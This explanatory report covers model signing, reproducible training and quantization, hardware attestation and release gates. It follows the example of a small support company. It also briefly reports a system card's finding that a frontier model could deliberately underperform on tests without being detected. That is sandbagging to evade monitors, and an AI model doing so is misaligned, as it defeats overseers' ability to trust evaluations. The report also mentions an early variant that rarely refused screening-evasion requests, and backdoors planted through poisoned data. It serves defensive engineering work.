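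- The signature on the record comes from the build service that the company uses. Otherwise a stranger could write a false record that lists the company's repository and sign it with another identity.
- The source is the company's training repository, on its main branch.
- The base model's digest matches the copy of Qwen3-8B that the engineers approved.
- The data digest is on the list of approved snapshots.
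- The output digests match the files that the server is about to load.

A rule that accepts only models built from the main branch is useful even when everyone is honest. An engineer might train a version on an experimental branch to try an idea, and the build service would give it a valid record. The rule keeps that model from reaching customers.

This comparison still assumes that nobody has compromised the build platform, a condition that Google (2025) also attaches to model signing.

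Tan and colleagues suggest a release gate with three outcomes: allow, quarantine and block. In their example, a team downloads an outside model that has no signing identity and is in a format that can run code when loaded. The gate quarantines the model and lists what is missing, so the team can ask for a signature or a safer format. Quarantine is useful while many publishers provide no records, because blocking every model without records might lead engineers to bypass the gate. But someone has to review the quarantined models.

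### CoSAI's three levels

*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), describes three maturity levels that companies can work through if they cannot do all of this at once.

At level 1, the publisher signs the finished model. The signature shows who signed it and whether anyone has changed the model since. Level 2 links signatures into a chain. The support team's signed statement would include the digest of the signed Qwen3-8B files, so a user could trace the fine-tuned model to its base. At level 3, the publisher adds structured statements about the training process, test results and legal compliance, and the user's software automatically checks these statements against a policy.

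CoSAI advises publishers to sign models as early as possible and users to verify them as late as possible, ideally just before loading them into memory. If a company signs a model only when it publishes, an insider can alter the model between training and publication. CoSAI therefore sees value in two attestations, one from the training process and one from publication.

The paper also recommends OMS over the alternatives because OMS handles very large models and leaves their files unchanged. These reasons are sensible, but one of the paper's editors, Mihai Maruseac, also leads the OMS project.

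CoSAI advises that a level 3 system accept a level 1 supplier by falling back to simpler checks. This advice needs more caution, because an attacker could replace a level 3 supplier's model and remove its provenance record, so that the user's system falls back to the checks that remain. To prevent this, the user should record the level each supplier has reached and refuse anything lower from that supplier.

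### The case for detection

Meiklejohn and colleagues argue that technical measures are unlikely to prevent most attacks on open models. Many of these attacks rely on lookalike names, stolen tokens or ordinary malware, which security engineers have tried to stop for decades without success. They therefore propose a public log of signatures to make tampering visible.

The researchers also acknowledge that critics could say other problems with open models are more urgent, the tools are changing too quickly for a standard, and any solution would add too much overhead. The timings above largely resolve the concern about overhead. Their reply on changing tools is that model hubs can add signing without changes to the training frameworks. They say less about urgency, only listing attacks that have already happened.

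Signing does not settle disputes about training data, so the paper also proposes that developers publish a short cryptographic commitment to the full list of their training data. If an author later asked whether the list included a certain book, the developer could prove whether it did without revealing anything else on the list. But the proof covers only the list, so a dishonest developer could leave the book off and train on it anyway. Other researchers have designed proofs that a model came from particular data without revealing the data. According to Meiklejohn and colleagues, none of these has yet worked for large models at a reasonable cost.

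### Who signs models today

NVIDIA has gone furthest among the large publishers in signing its models. It told CoSAI that every NVIDIA model published in its NGC catalogue since March 2025 has had an OMS signature. NVIDIA says these signatures cover the weights, settings and tokenizer together. IBM signs some of its Granite models and publishes the email address that users should expect as the signer.

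Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and datasets, has tested automatic signing. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes how Kaggle's usual upload tools sign each model in the background with the uploader's identity. The site then verifies the signature and displays the result. OpenSSF calls this an experimental prototype and does not say how many models it covered.

Hugging Face has long let publishers sign each change to a repository with their own key. Meiklejohn and colleagues report that fewer than 2% of its models use this method. Signing this way also gives less protection than OMS, because a repository can mix signed and unsigned changes.

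*Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (Schorlemmer, Kalu and colleagues, 2024) measured the quality of signatures up to December 2023. On Hugging Face, it covered 128,338 models with at least five saved changes.

| Registry | What it stores | Approach to signing | Signatures that were good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Docker Hub | Container images | Built-in signing tool | 100% |
| Maven Central | Java packages | Required since 2005 | 68.5% |
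| PyPI | Python packages | Discouraged from 2018, ended in 2023 | 50.2% |
| Hugging Face | Models | Optional, with no stated policy | 20.2% |

The figures are not fully comparable. Docker's tool does not allow anyone to upload a bad signature, so the researchers counted every signature there as good. Hugging Face did not publish its users' keys, so the researchers relied on whether the website marked a change as verified. A change without that mark may be honest work by someone who never registered a key.

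The study found that nearly all packages on Maven Central had signatures because the registry required them, while signing on PyPI declined after the site stopped encouraging it. Well-known attacks such as SolarWinds had no measurable effect on signing. People who had signed a package once usually continued. The 2% signing rate on Hugging Face therefore probably reflects the site's policy more than publishers' indifference to security, and automatic signing at upload could raise it quickly.

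These measurements predate OMS, and nobody appears to have published a count of OMS signatures on Hugging Face. Many people run smaller, quantized copies made by someone else. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* notes that a signature on such a copy shows who made it but not that it came from the signed original.

### Unsafe models, stolen identities and unchecked signatures

A signed model may still contain a backdoor, and CoSAI accepts that signing does not guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness. It suggests that publishers sign specific claims, such as a score on a named test, so that users can stop trusting a publisher who lied, but this only works if someone repeats the test and discovers the lie. Signing more dependably reduces the number of people who can tamper with a model unnoticed. Anyone who can write to the hub, a mirror or the company's storage could alter an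 unsigned model unnoticed, but doing the same to a signed one requires compromising the publisher's identity or build process.

A thief who takes over a publisher's account can create valid model signatures in the publisher's name. Short-lived certificates leave no old key to steal, but a stolen login is enough to get a new certificate. The main defense is that these signatures leave a trace in a public log. PyPI's *A tool for signing and verifying ML models* advises publishers to watch the log for their own identity, and Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* argues for the same monitoring to catch an insider who signs a model without permission.

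The log helps only if someone compares each entry with the publisher's real releases, and users may load the malicious model before anyone does. The malicious model's signature remains valid after the publisher recovers the account, because the certificate was valid when the model was signed. The publisher therefore has to announce the digests of the malicious files, and users need a way to block them. A company can make its signing identity harder to steal by signing only through its release workflow, so that an employee's stolen email account is not enough to sign a model as the company.

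The most damaging objection to signing at present is that few users verify signatures. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) describes enforcement on the serving side as still manual, although publishers such as NVIDIA sign their models. As long as most models are unsigned, users have no reason to be suspicious of a missing signature, so an attacker can delete the signature file instead of stealing an identity.

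Hubs can verify signatures for everyone and mark the models that pass. This would stop many impostors, but users would then depend on the hub, and an attacker who controlled it could display the mark on any model. The log also lets a few careful people protect many others, since a publisher who finds a false entry can warn everyone. Maruseac and colleagues recommend verifying a model when it reaches the hub, when a team selects it for an application, and when a team uses it to build another model. Software can run all three checks automatically.

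The support team can act without waiting for the hubs. Its download script can list the publishers that sign their models, with the identity expected for each, and refuse any model from them without a valid signature. If a publisher has not signed a base model, the team can check the model once, sign its own copy and require that signature in every later job. The team's signature would show that the files are the ones the engineers approved, though it would not prove who made the original.

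## Can a training run or a model conversion be repeated and checked?

A user who relies on a provenance record has to trust the build service that signed it. The user depends less on that service if an independent party can rebuild the file from the same source on another machine and get the same digest. Developers of ordinary software call this a reproducible build. To hide a change, an attacker would have to make it on both machines.

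The developers of Debian, a widely used version of Linux, test whether builds can be repeated by building packages twice under deliberately different conditions. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* cites a success rate of about 96.9% for one Debian release. When two builds of ordinary software differ, the cause is often a timestamp or folder name copied into the file, which developers can remove without affecting the program. Differences between two training runs are harder to remove because they are in the weights themselves.

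### Why two honest training runs can differ

Training consists largely of long sums, and a computer rounds after each addition because it stores a limited number of digits. Suppose it keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4.

- If it starts with 100, the first addition gives 100.4, which rounds to 100. The second addition gives 100 again.
- If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8. Adding 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101.

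The order of addition also affects results in bfloat16, a two-byte number format common in training, where (256 + 1) + 1 gives 256 but 256 + (1 + 1) gives 258. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) notes that storing more digits reduces such differences but is not guaranteed to eliminate them.

A graphics processor splits a long sum among thousands of small units and then combines their partial results. The order in which it combines them can depend on which unit finishes first, and different processor models divide the work differently. *Hawkeye* (2026) gives a calculation that comes to 0 on an NVIDIA L40S processor and 0.0020 on an NVIDIA A100. Each training step starts from the weights that the previous step produced, so a small early difference affects every later step.

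Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) describe several other causes in *OPEN-1B*. Their company, Gensyn, had to remove all of them because it wanted outsiders to be able to repeat every step of a language model's training exactly.

| Cause | Why results differ | Gensyn's solution |
|---|---|---|
| Order of sums | Each type of processor adds in its own order | One fixed order everywhere |
| Multiplying and then adding | Some programs round once at the end, others after each operation | Always round after each operation |
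| Numbers very close to zero | Some processors keep them, others turn them into zero | Always turn them into zero |
| Random seeds | The same seed produces different random numbers on different processors | Compute each random number from the seed and its position in the sequence |
| Order of the data | A different number of processors changes which examples the model sees together | Fix one sequence of examples before dividing it among the processors |

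Library versions also affect whether results can be reproduced. PyTorch has a deterministic mode, which replaces operations whose results can vary and stops with an error if it has no replacement. But PyTorch guarantees identical results only for one release on one platform, according to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026).

### What repeatable training costs

Making a run repeatable on identical machines adds much less overhead than making it repeatable on any machine. On identical machines, the overhead comes mainly from processors waiting for one another so that they add numbers in a fixed order. *DASH* (2026) reports that this reduces training throughput by up to 37.9%. Its better schedule speeds up the slowed part of the calculation by up to 1.28 times. It also describes deterministic training as increasingly standard in industry. *Taming Bitwise Behavior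 in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* cites DeepSeek-V4 as a frontier model with a fully deterministic training system.

Developers also train some models with reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers and receives scores for them. To repeat such a run, they have to make the generated text repeatable as well. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that the team behind SGLang, a program for running language models, reduced the overhead of repeatable text generation to about 34% and then helped extend the method to reinforcement learning.

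Identical machines may be enough for the support team. It could rerun its two-hour fine-tuning job on a second rented machine with the same processor model, container image, data snapshot and seed, then compare the digests of the weights from the two runs. If the digests differed, someone would have to find out why.

An outside auditor may not have the same processors as the developer. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) describes a method that rounds intermediate results so that small differences do not accumulate. The method gave identical results on three types of NVIDIA processor, both in training an image-recognition model and in fine-tuning GPT-2, an early language model.

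Gensyn went further with Open-1B, a model with 1.6 billion weights that it released in September 2026. An auditor can check a training step on an ordinary NVIDIA or Apple graphics processor, or without one. The auditor's computer works through each cluster processor's share of the step in turn and adds the results in the order the cluster used. It then updates the weights and compares their digest with the one Gensyn published for that step. Training took 48 processors about a month, so nobody could realistically repeat the whole run on one computer. Gensyn plans for many volunteers to check different steps.

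By Gensyn's own measurements, this slowed processing considerably. On six machines with eight processors each, ordinary PyTorch handled 5.2 times as many tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads) per second as Gensyn's system. On one machine the ratio was 6.8, partly because PyTorch was no longer held back by the slow network between machines, which affected it more than Gensyn's system. Donaghy and colleagues describe the slowdown as about fivefold, but that figure leaves out the digests that the real run computed after every step. With the digests, their system handled 169,400 tokens per second on six machines, compared with PyTorch's 1,136,000, a nearly sevenfold slowdown.

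Gensyn trained Open-1B on about a tenth as much text as a comparable open model, partly because of the cost, and Open-1B scores worse on standard tests. Gensyn describes its calculation library as proprietary, so an audit that uses the library still depends partly on the developer.

A complete audit would show that Gensyn used the data it declared. It could therefore expose a backdoor that came from undeclared data, but not one already in the published dataset. *Training Witnesses* (2026) describes another way to check a run as it happens, in which the developer wraps each training step in software that sends a certificate to the verifier.

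### Rebuilding a converted model

Converting a model should be easier to repeat than training one. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, a 2026 preprint by Wei-Liang Liu and Cheng-Yen Tsai, finds that the main obstacle to repeating a conversion is missing information. They studied quantized models in the GGUF format, the kind the support team produces when it converts its fine-tuned model to a smaller file.

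To quantize each weight to about four bits, the converter typically divides the weights into small blocks, gives each weight a code from 0 to 15, and stores a scale for each block. The program that runs the model multiplies the code by the scale to get an approximate weight. For example, code 7 with a scale of 0.02 gives 0.14. Many formats also store an offset. The converter searches for the scale that gives each block the smallest error. When two scales are almost equally good, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the converter picks, and so change the codes in the block.

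Liu and Tsai define the Independent Verifiability Rate as the number of files that an outsider can rebuild bit for bit, divided by the number of files examined. They took the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026 and excluded two that had no GGUF weights. From each of the remaining 198, they examined one file. To count as verifiable, a file needed four things:

- The original weights had to be available.
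- The publisher had to state the version of the converter.
- If the publisher had used a calibration file, that file had to be available. Such a file holds measurements of which weights matter most, made by running the model on sample text.
- The publisher had to record the build environment, such as the compiler, the processor type and the arithmetic settings.

None of the 198 met all four conditions. The build environment was missing every time, partly because GGUF has no field for it. Publishers could have described the environment on the model's web page, but a search of all 198 pages found none that did so fully. Only 19 pages gave the llama.cpp release used for the conversion.

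The researchers tried to rebuild eight files from four of these repositories, all from one publisher that discloses more than most. They worked on x86, the processor design in most servers, and on arm64, the design in recent Apple computers. The information on the repositories' pages was enough to rebuild only one of the eight files. The researchers then supplied two settings that the pages left out.

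| Files | Rebuilt from the page alone | Rebuilt with both settings on x86 | Rebuilt with both settings on arm64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit versions of three Qwen3.5 models | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| 8-bit versions of the same models | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| 8-bit version of Qwen2.5-7B | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| 4-bit version of Qwen2.5-7B | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 |
| Total | 1 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 5 of 8 |

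One missing setting determines whether the compiled converter rounds once or twice when it multiplies and then adds. The other lists the parts of the model that the publisher stored at higher precision. "Q4_K_M", the usual name for a common 4-bit format, does not fully specify this list, but a verifier can read it from the finished file.

The 4-bit version of Qwen2.5-7B came from an older llama.cpp release that adapts the converter to the machine that compiles it. The researchers never found a matching environment. In each of the two 8-bit files that failed only on arm64, one table of weights had blocks of zeros with different bytes but the same numerical values. The difference is harmless but changes the digest.

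### What zero out of 198 means

The result shows that publishers don't record enough for an outsider to rebuild their files by following the record, not that anyone tampered with the files or that they are impossible to rebuild. For 148 of the 198, the original weights and any calibration file appeared to be available, although this count sometimes relied on the weights of a parent model. Liu and Tsai's trial rebuilt three of the 198 files by guessing the environment, but nobody has measured how many others a verifier could rebuild this way.

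The study is a preprint, and its rebuilding trial was small. The researchers repeated it successfully on one IBM model, but that conversion came from the same publisher. Their repository list and scripts are public, so others can check the count.

A change to compiler settings solves part of the problem. Liu and Tsai tested four quantized formats and found that default builds of the converter produced different files on x86 and arm64 for three of them. When they told the compiler to round after each operation, the files matched for all four formats. The change had no measurable effect on quality in the one model they tested for it. The llama.cpp project had not made this setting the default by September 2026.

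Calibration files are harder to reproduce. The researchers recomputed one from the same model and sample text, and none of its 186 entries matched the published file exactly. Using the new file changed 141 of the 335 tables of weights in the quantized model. Publishers therefore need to release the calibration file itself and record its digest.

The support team can follow this advice with little effort. It can convert its model on two separate runners, using the same converter release and the recommended compiler setting, and put the file into the registry only if the digests match. This would reveal tampering on one of the runners. But a malicious converter would produce the same bad file on both, so the team still has to review the converter before pinning it. Rebuilding also doesn't catch original weights that someone has prepared so that harmful behaviour appears only after quantization,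 because the conversion itself hasn't been tampered with.

### How far spot checks go

Checking a random sample of a model's blocks takes less computation than rebuilding them all. If an attacker has altered 1% of the blocks, the chance that 300 randomly chosen blocks are all intact is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So 300 checks have about a 95% chance of finding at least one altered block, however large the model is.

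The number of checks needed rises quickly if the attacker changes less. In Liu and Tsai's example, a model has seven billion weights in about 27 million blocks, and an attacker has altered 100 of the blocks. A verifier would need up to about 810,000 checks for the same 95% chance. Audits of training runs have the same problem. Open-1B's training had about 81,000 steps, so if the developer had cheated in only one, auditors would have to replay about 77,000 different, randomly chosen steps to have a 95% chance of finding it. Donaghy and colleagues cite research showing that a few data points can be enough to plant a backdoor. Spot checks are therefore better at detecting a developer who secretly used a different dataset throughout than one who added a few poisoned examples.

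Each check also needs an exact answer to compare with. A single mismatch proves that something is wrong only if untampered rebuilds always give the same bytes. Otherwise, a mismatch could come from tampering or rounding, and 300 checks may produce several mismatches in an untampered file.

A verifier could instead tolerate small differences, but an attacker can then make changes small enough to be accepted. In one of Liu and Tsai's tests, untampered rebuilds on different machines varied so much that about two million small changes to a model with 1.5 billion weights could have gone unnoticed. They also made a targeted change that stayed below every warning threshold, after which the model completed "the opposite of hot is" with "hot".

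### Signed statements from trusted hardware

If nobody can repeat a run exactly, hardware with a trusted execution environment can provide evidence of what happened during the run. This environment is a protected area of a computer that even the machine's administrator should not be able to read or change. Remote attestation helps with checking a build because the processor signs a statement about the software in the protected area. Companies also use trusted execution environments to keep weights secret.

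*PAL*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) applies this to training, fine-tuning and quantization on an Intel processor and an NVIDIA H100 graphics processor. For the support team's fine-tuning job, the method would work roughly as follows.

1. The team requests the job and sends a random number, called a challenge, which prevents anyone from answering with an old statement.
2. The Intel processor computes a digest of the software as the protected area starts. The graphics processor supplies a signed report on its own settings.
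3. The fine-tuning program computes digests of the base model and the support requests as it reads them into protected memory. It trains the model and computes a digest of the new weights.
4. The Intel hardware signs a statement that combines these digests with the challenge and the graphics processor's report.
5. A verifier checks the signatures and compares the digests with those of the approved program, base model and data snapshot.

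The verifier doesn't have to repeat the training, so rounding differences no longer matter. The verifier also needs only a digest of the data, not the data itself. But this evidence is only as reliable as the several other parties it depends on.

| Whom the verifier must trust | What could go wrong |
|---|---|
| The maker of the main processor, such as Intel or AMD | An attacker obtains a signing key and forges statements |
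| The maker of the graphics processor, usually NVIDIA | A flaw lets a processor report protection that it doesn't have |
| Whoever publishes the list of approved digests | The list includes a malicious program |
| The author of the approved program | The program records one dataset and trains on another |
| Anyone who can physically reach the machine | They install equipment that extracts secrets |

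The overhead is far lower than Gensyn's. Asad and Grunseid (2026) compared the same machine with and without protection, using eight NVIDIA B200 processors, in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. Training in the common two-byte format took 11% to 13% longer because the processors had to encrypt what they sent to one another. With a one-byte format, the overhead rose to 24%. Running a finished model added only about 1% to 3% if the software was well configured. Both researchers work for Confidential.ai, which has an interest in low figures, and they did not measure the overhead of starting the protected area or producing the signed statement.

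Chantasantitam and colleagues measured how much time the digests and signatures added on a machine already running in protected mode. Fine-tuning an eight-billion-weight Llama model with data read from disk took 262 minutes instead of 258. Quantizing the model took about 5% longer. Analysing or preparing a dataset while computing a digest for each record took 60% to 74% longer, but a developer needs to do this only once for each dataset.

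Large training runs are harder to cover. The H100 does not encrypt its memory or its direct links to other graphics processors, according to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025). NVIDIA's next generation, Blackwell, added this encryption, but *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) found that a customer renting several Blackwell processors still could not verify the software and routing tables that connect them. Chantasantitam and colleagues leave training across many machines to future work.

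Researchers have also broken the protection itself. *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes two attacks from 2025, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, which extract secrets through a device installed between a server's memory and its memory slots. SC Media reports that TEE.fail could expose the keys that sign attestations, that attackers could also use these keys against NVIDIA's protected mode, and that neither Intel nor AMD planned a fix. Intel (2025) said that its technology is still not designed to prevent physical attacks of this type. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, forged attestations on an older generation of AMD server processors using only software, without physical access.

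*TEE Anchor* notes that physical attacks are harder in a well-guarded data centre. This helps the support team if it rents a protected server from a large cloud provider and mainly fears other customers or a hacked administrator account. It is less reassuring to a regulator or customer who doubts a developer's claims about a model trained in the developer's own data centre, because the guards there work for the developer. They would have stronger evidence if the developer trained the model on an independent provider's machines, or if outsiders could repeat at least some of the steps.

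## What should a model have to pass before release?

An exact rebuild or a signed statement from trusted hardware can show how the support team made its model, but tests are needed to show whether the model answers customers well. A release gate is the check that determines whether a candidate version may go into service. It has to establish that the test results are good enough and that they came from testing that candidate.

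For the support company, the candidate is everything that determines what customers read: the quantized model file, the tokenizer, the chat template, the serving settings and any filter on the replies.

### Which results count as evidence

The company first needs a machine-readable policy that lists the required checks. The pass marks below are examples. The team should set its own before it sees any scores, because it is tempting to lower a pass mark that a finished model has just missed.

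| Check | What the candidate must achieve | What the result depends on | Who may sign, and how long the result lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer quality | 90% acceptable replies to 500 unseen requests | Model file, test set, test script, serving settings | Evaluation workflow, 30 days |
| Privacy | No customer details in 2,000 attempts to extract them | Model file, data snapshot, test script | Evaluation workflow, 30 days |
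| File scan | Permitted formats only | Every file in the bundle, scanner version | Security workflow, 7 days |
| Package flaws | No serious unpatched flaw | Container image, current advisories | Security workflow, 1 day |
| Provenance | Approved code, base model and data | Provenance record, lists of approved digests | Build service, no limit |
| Suitability | A written judgement that the model fits the job | The results above, the intended use | Head of customer support, 30 days |

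The people who train the model can run any of these tests for their own use, but their results don't count toward release approval. A team of three may have nobody free to act as an independent tester. In that case, an automated workflow can sign the results, as long as a colleague must approve any change to the workflow.

Frontier developers test for more than this. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), released with the company's flagship model in September, covers jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat a model's refusals), prompt injection, deception and obedience to restrictions. It also includes outside evaluations by the UK's AI Security Institute and the testing organisation Apollo Research. OpenAI cautions that the absence of observed failures does not show that the model is reliable in other settings. When testers pushed Astra to evade its monitors, it could deliberately do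 badly on a test without being detected. A release gate relies on the test score, so it cannot correct for a model that recognised the test and manipulated the result.

### Why "all jobs passed" is weaker

Many pipelines release a model once every automated job reports success. Suppose a checkpoint, a copy of the weights saved during training, scores 93% in the support team's evaluation job on Monday. On Tuesday an engineer trains the model a little more to make its replies shorter. Because the test script and test set have not changed, the pipeline reuses Monday's result, which saves an hour of processor time. Every job passes, and the pipeline registers Tuesday's weights, which nobody has tested. The shorter replies might leave out the conditions for a refund.

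The gate could have caught this if Monday's result had included the digest of the tested file, because Tuesday's file has a different digest. The gate's decision should be equally specific. In a design from *Building the ethical AI framework of the future* (2026), the gate reports each measured value, its threshold and the rule applied, along with the digests and signers of the supporting files. A failure blocks promotion to the next stage. The paper reports no measurements of how well the design works.

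Outside testers also need to know which version a result describes. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests for biological misuse that began on 26 October. With OpenAI's separate filters turned off, an early variant rarely refused requests about evading screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every such request. Attributing either variant's result to the other would have led to the wrong conclusion. SecureBio describes the variants as the same underlying checkpoint with different safeguards, so a digest of the weights alone might not have distinguished them.

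### When an old result may stand in for a new one

The team could avoid stale results by rerunning every check after every change, but it would spend much of that effort retesting things that a corrected typing error in the documentation cannot affect. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla (2026), in *Reusing Assurance Evidence in AI Pipelines*, an October preprint by two independent researchers, worked out when reuse is safe. Their gate accepts a stored result only if it meets six conditions:

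1. The signature is valid and belongs to someone whom the policy authorises for that particular check.
2. The rules for the check have not changed since it ran. These rules set its inputs, its permitted signers and the maximum age of its results.
3. The candidate has the same intended use, setting and risk level as the one in the record.
4. The record lists exactly the inputs that the policy requires, and each has the same digest in the candidate.
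5. The result has not expired.
6. The result is a pass.

The inputs to Monday's evaluation would no longer match, because the model file has a new digest. A good result for a model that drafts replies for employees to read first would also not apply to a version that answers customers directly, because the intended use is different.

The gate then verifies that the team built the candidate under the current policy and that every check required at its risk level has a valid result. If a valid result is missing, the gate holds the release. A team can't avoid required checks by calling a high-risk system low-risk, because the risk classification is also a required check with a signed result.

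Mukhopadhyay and Nalla also separate the gate from the planner, the program that decides which checks to rerun. The gate works out the list of required checks from the policy and never reads the planner's decision. A faulty planner can therefore waste processor time or delay a release, but it cannot get a candidate released without a valid result for each required check.

### Nine ways to get past a gate

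The researchers built a prototype and compared it with two simpler gates that they consider close to common practice. The first releases a model once every check the planner scheduled has passed. The second requires the current policy and a signed pass for each mandatory check, but does not verify who signed the pass or which files and use it covers.

| What goes wrong | Gate that trusts the planner | Signature-only gate | Full gate |
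|---|---|---|---|
| The planner skips a fairness test after the data changes | Releases | Releases | Blocks |
| A team presents results from a different deployment | Releases | Releases | Blocks |
| Someone edits a failed privacy result into a pass | Releases | Blocks | Blocks |
| The model team signs its own robustness result | Releases | Releases | Blocks |
| A result is too old | Blocks | Releases | Blocks |
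| The policy changes just before release | Releases | Blocks | Blocks |
| A team submits a high-risk system as low-risk | Releases | Releases | Blocks |
| A required test never ran | Releases | Blocks | Blocks |
| The definition of the groups in a fairness test changes, but the test's list of inputs omits it | Releases | Releases | Releases |
| Total blocked | 1 of 9 | 3 of 9 | 8 of 9 |

All three gates also released two legitimate candidates and blocked one that had genuinely failed a test. The full gate typically verifies nine results in under half a millisecond.

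The score of eight out of nine reflects how the gate's logic handled scenarios the researchers chose, so it is not a success rate against real attackers. The researchers also assumed that nobody had stolen a signing key, that authorised testers reported what they measured, and that the policy and the gate's code were protected. The comparison does show that a signature achieves little if the gate doesn't check what the signer was allowed to sign.

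### The input that nobody listed

The scenario that got past every gate can happen without an attacker. If a test depends on a file missing from its list of inputs, someone can change that file and the old result will still meet all six conditions. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla looked at DVC to find out how often this happens. DVC saves snapshots of data and can also run a pipeline. A project lists the inputs and settings of each stage, and DVC reruns a stage only if its definition or something on its list changes.

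The researchers replayed 38,083 commits from 714 public DVC pipelines, treating each stage as a check and its output as the evidence. A program read each stage's Python code to find the other project files it imports and the settings files it names. The researchers counted a result as outdated if one of these files had changed but DVC's rule would have kept the old output. They compared five rules for deciding what to rerun.

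| What the pipeline reruns | Share of stage runs needed | Commits with an outdated result | The same, counting changes to the software environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Stages whose listed inputs changed (DVC's rule) | 16.6% | 3.3% | 13.2% |
| The same, with imported code added to the lists | 18.4% | 0.4% | 10.5% |
| The same, with imported code and the software environment added | 26.2% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
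| DVC's rule, but everything after a change that no stage lists | 54.7% | 0.4% | 0.4% |

Under DVC's own rule, reuse avoided 83.4% of stage runs, but 218 of the 714 pipelines (31%) reused an outdated result at least once. Adding imported code to the listed inputs removed most of these cases and still avoided 81.6% of the runs. The last rule, which reruns everything whenever an unexplained file changes, was about as safe as listing the imports and the environment but needed twice as many runs. The support team would do better to generate its input lists from the code and add the container image's digest to each list.

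Outdated results were most common in evaluation stages, which produce the scores that a gate uses. Of the evaluation results that DVC's rule would have reused, 4.9% were outdated, compared with 2.8% for training and 2.0% for data preparation. When the researchers ran their full gate over the same histories, it released all 1,237 commits in which they had found an outdated result.

The assessor's office of Cook County, Illinois, uses one of the pipelines to produce initial valuations of homes. In January 2024 a developer corrected a line in the evaluation script, which calculates how evenly the model treats different properties. The old line had capped each estimated value at 1 before that calculation, and the new line made 1 the minimum. The project had not listed the script as an input, so DVC's rule would have kept the old statistics. The researchers found reuse of outdated results in 83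 of the 264 commits before August 2024, when the office added its scripts to its lists of inputs, and in none of the 141 commits after that.

### How far to trust the replay

The researchers checked 40 randomly chosen cases by hand. In 36 of them, the stage did depend on a file missing from its list, and the other four were errors by the analysis program. The change to the missing file plausibly altered the result in 14 of the 36 cases, for example by rewriting the instructions given to AI agents in a benchmark. In the other 22 it was harmless, such as an added helper function that nothing used yet. If the same proportions hold across the whole replay, about 1.2% of commits reused a result that was probably wrong. This is a fairer measure of the practical danger than 3.3%.

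Their attempt to confirm this by running the code was much less successful. They sampled 40 cases and tried to run the unchanged version twice and the changed version once. Only three cases gave consistent results, and in one of those the output differed between the two versions. Most of the others failed because of missing files, missing packages or errors in the code. This is better evidence of how rarely anyone can rerun a public pipeline from what it declares than of how often reuse goes wrong.

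The sample is also unlike the release pipeline of a large company. Public DVC projects include a lot of coursework and personal experiments, and only 22 of the 714 had five or more stars (GitHub users' bookmarks). Most commits are not candidates for release. The count misses files that a program chooses while running and includes imports that do not matter, so it has errors in both directions. The study is a preprint, though its scripts and list of repositories are public. Companies may list their inputs more carefully than these projects do, or less carefully, so the percentages may not apply to them. But the Cook County case shows that the fault also occurs in a maintained pipeline with public consequences.

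### Rerunning a sample of the checks

A team can look for incomplete lists by rerunning a random sample of the reused checks and comparing the new results with the stored ones. If the team reruns a share ρ of them in each release, and a faulty list lets an outdated result through in n releases, the chance of missing the fault every time is (1 − ρ)ⁿ.

If the team reruns 10% of its reused checks, it has a 90% chance of missing the fault in any one release. The chance of missing it in all 20 of 20 releases is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. Rerunning 20% of the checks reduces this to about 1%. At the 10% rate, the team will take ten releases on average to find the fault, and customers will already have received the earlier ones.

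The formula assumes that rerunning the affected check always reveals a difference. In the manual audit, only 35% of the changes plausibly altered the result. If each rerun has only a 35% chance of exposing the fault, the chance of missing it over 20 releases rises to 0.965²⁰, or about 49%.

How the team responds to a fault matters more than the sampling rate. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla simulated a 10% sample on the real histories, assuming that every outdated input changed the output. Adding only the missing file to the list after each discovery reduced the commits with outdated results by 22%, because developers kept creating new files that nobody listed. Switching to automatically generated lists after the first discovery reduced them by 55%, and using such lists from the start reduced them by 87%.

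### Who may approve a release

Separation of duties means that no one controls enough steps to release a model alone. At the support company, the engineer who trains a model should not be able to sign its test results, approve its release or edit the policy. The restriction on editing the policy is easy to forget, but without it the engineer could get a failing model through the quality check by lowering the threshold from 90% to 80%, without forging a score.

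Two-person approval adds a deliberate decision before release. The gate should reject an approval from the account that submitted the candidate, and each approval should include the candidate's digest, so that it becomes invalid if anyone changes a file. The approval page should show which scores fell since the last version and which barely passed, because approvers are more likely to notice a problem there than in a long list of passed checks. Two approvers who share a manager and a deadline provide less protection than an engineer and someone from customer support.

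The company will eventually need an exception. Suppose the model in service starts revealing account numbers. A corrected version is ready, but the answer-quality test cannot run because the evaluation service is down. Two people could sign an exception that lists the new version's digest, the missing test, the reason and an expiry time 48 hours away. The exception would apply only to that test and that file.

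An exception's expiry date has to be enforced after release as well. If only the release gate checks the date, nothing happens when the exception expires, because the model is already running. The serving system has to check the date too, or an alarm has to alert someone who can run the overdue test or withdraw the model. Renewing the exception should require two new approvals, so that a temporary exception doesn't become permanent unnoticed.

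Waiving a test that the candidate failed is more serious than waiving one that could not run, because it means releasing a known fault rather than accepting an unknown risk for a short time. The company should reserve that decision for someone senior who will answer for the consequences. Nobody should be able to waive the digest comparison, since without it there is no way to tell which file the exception covers.

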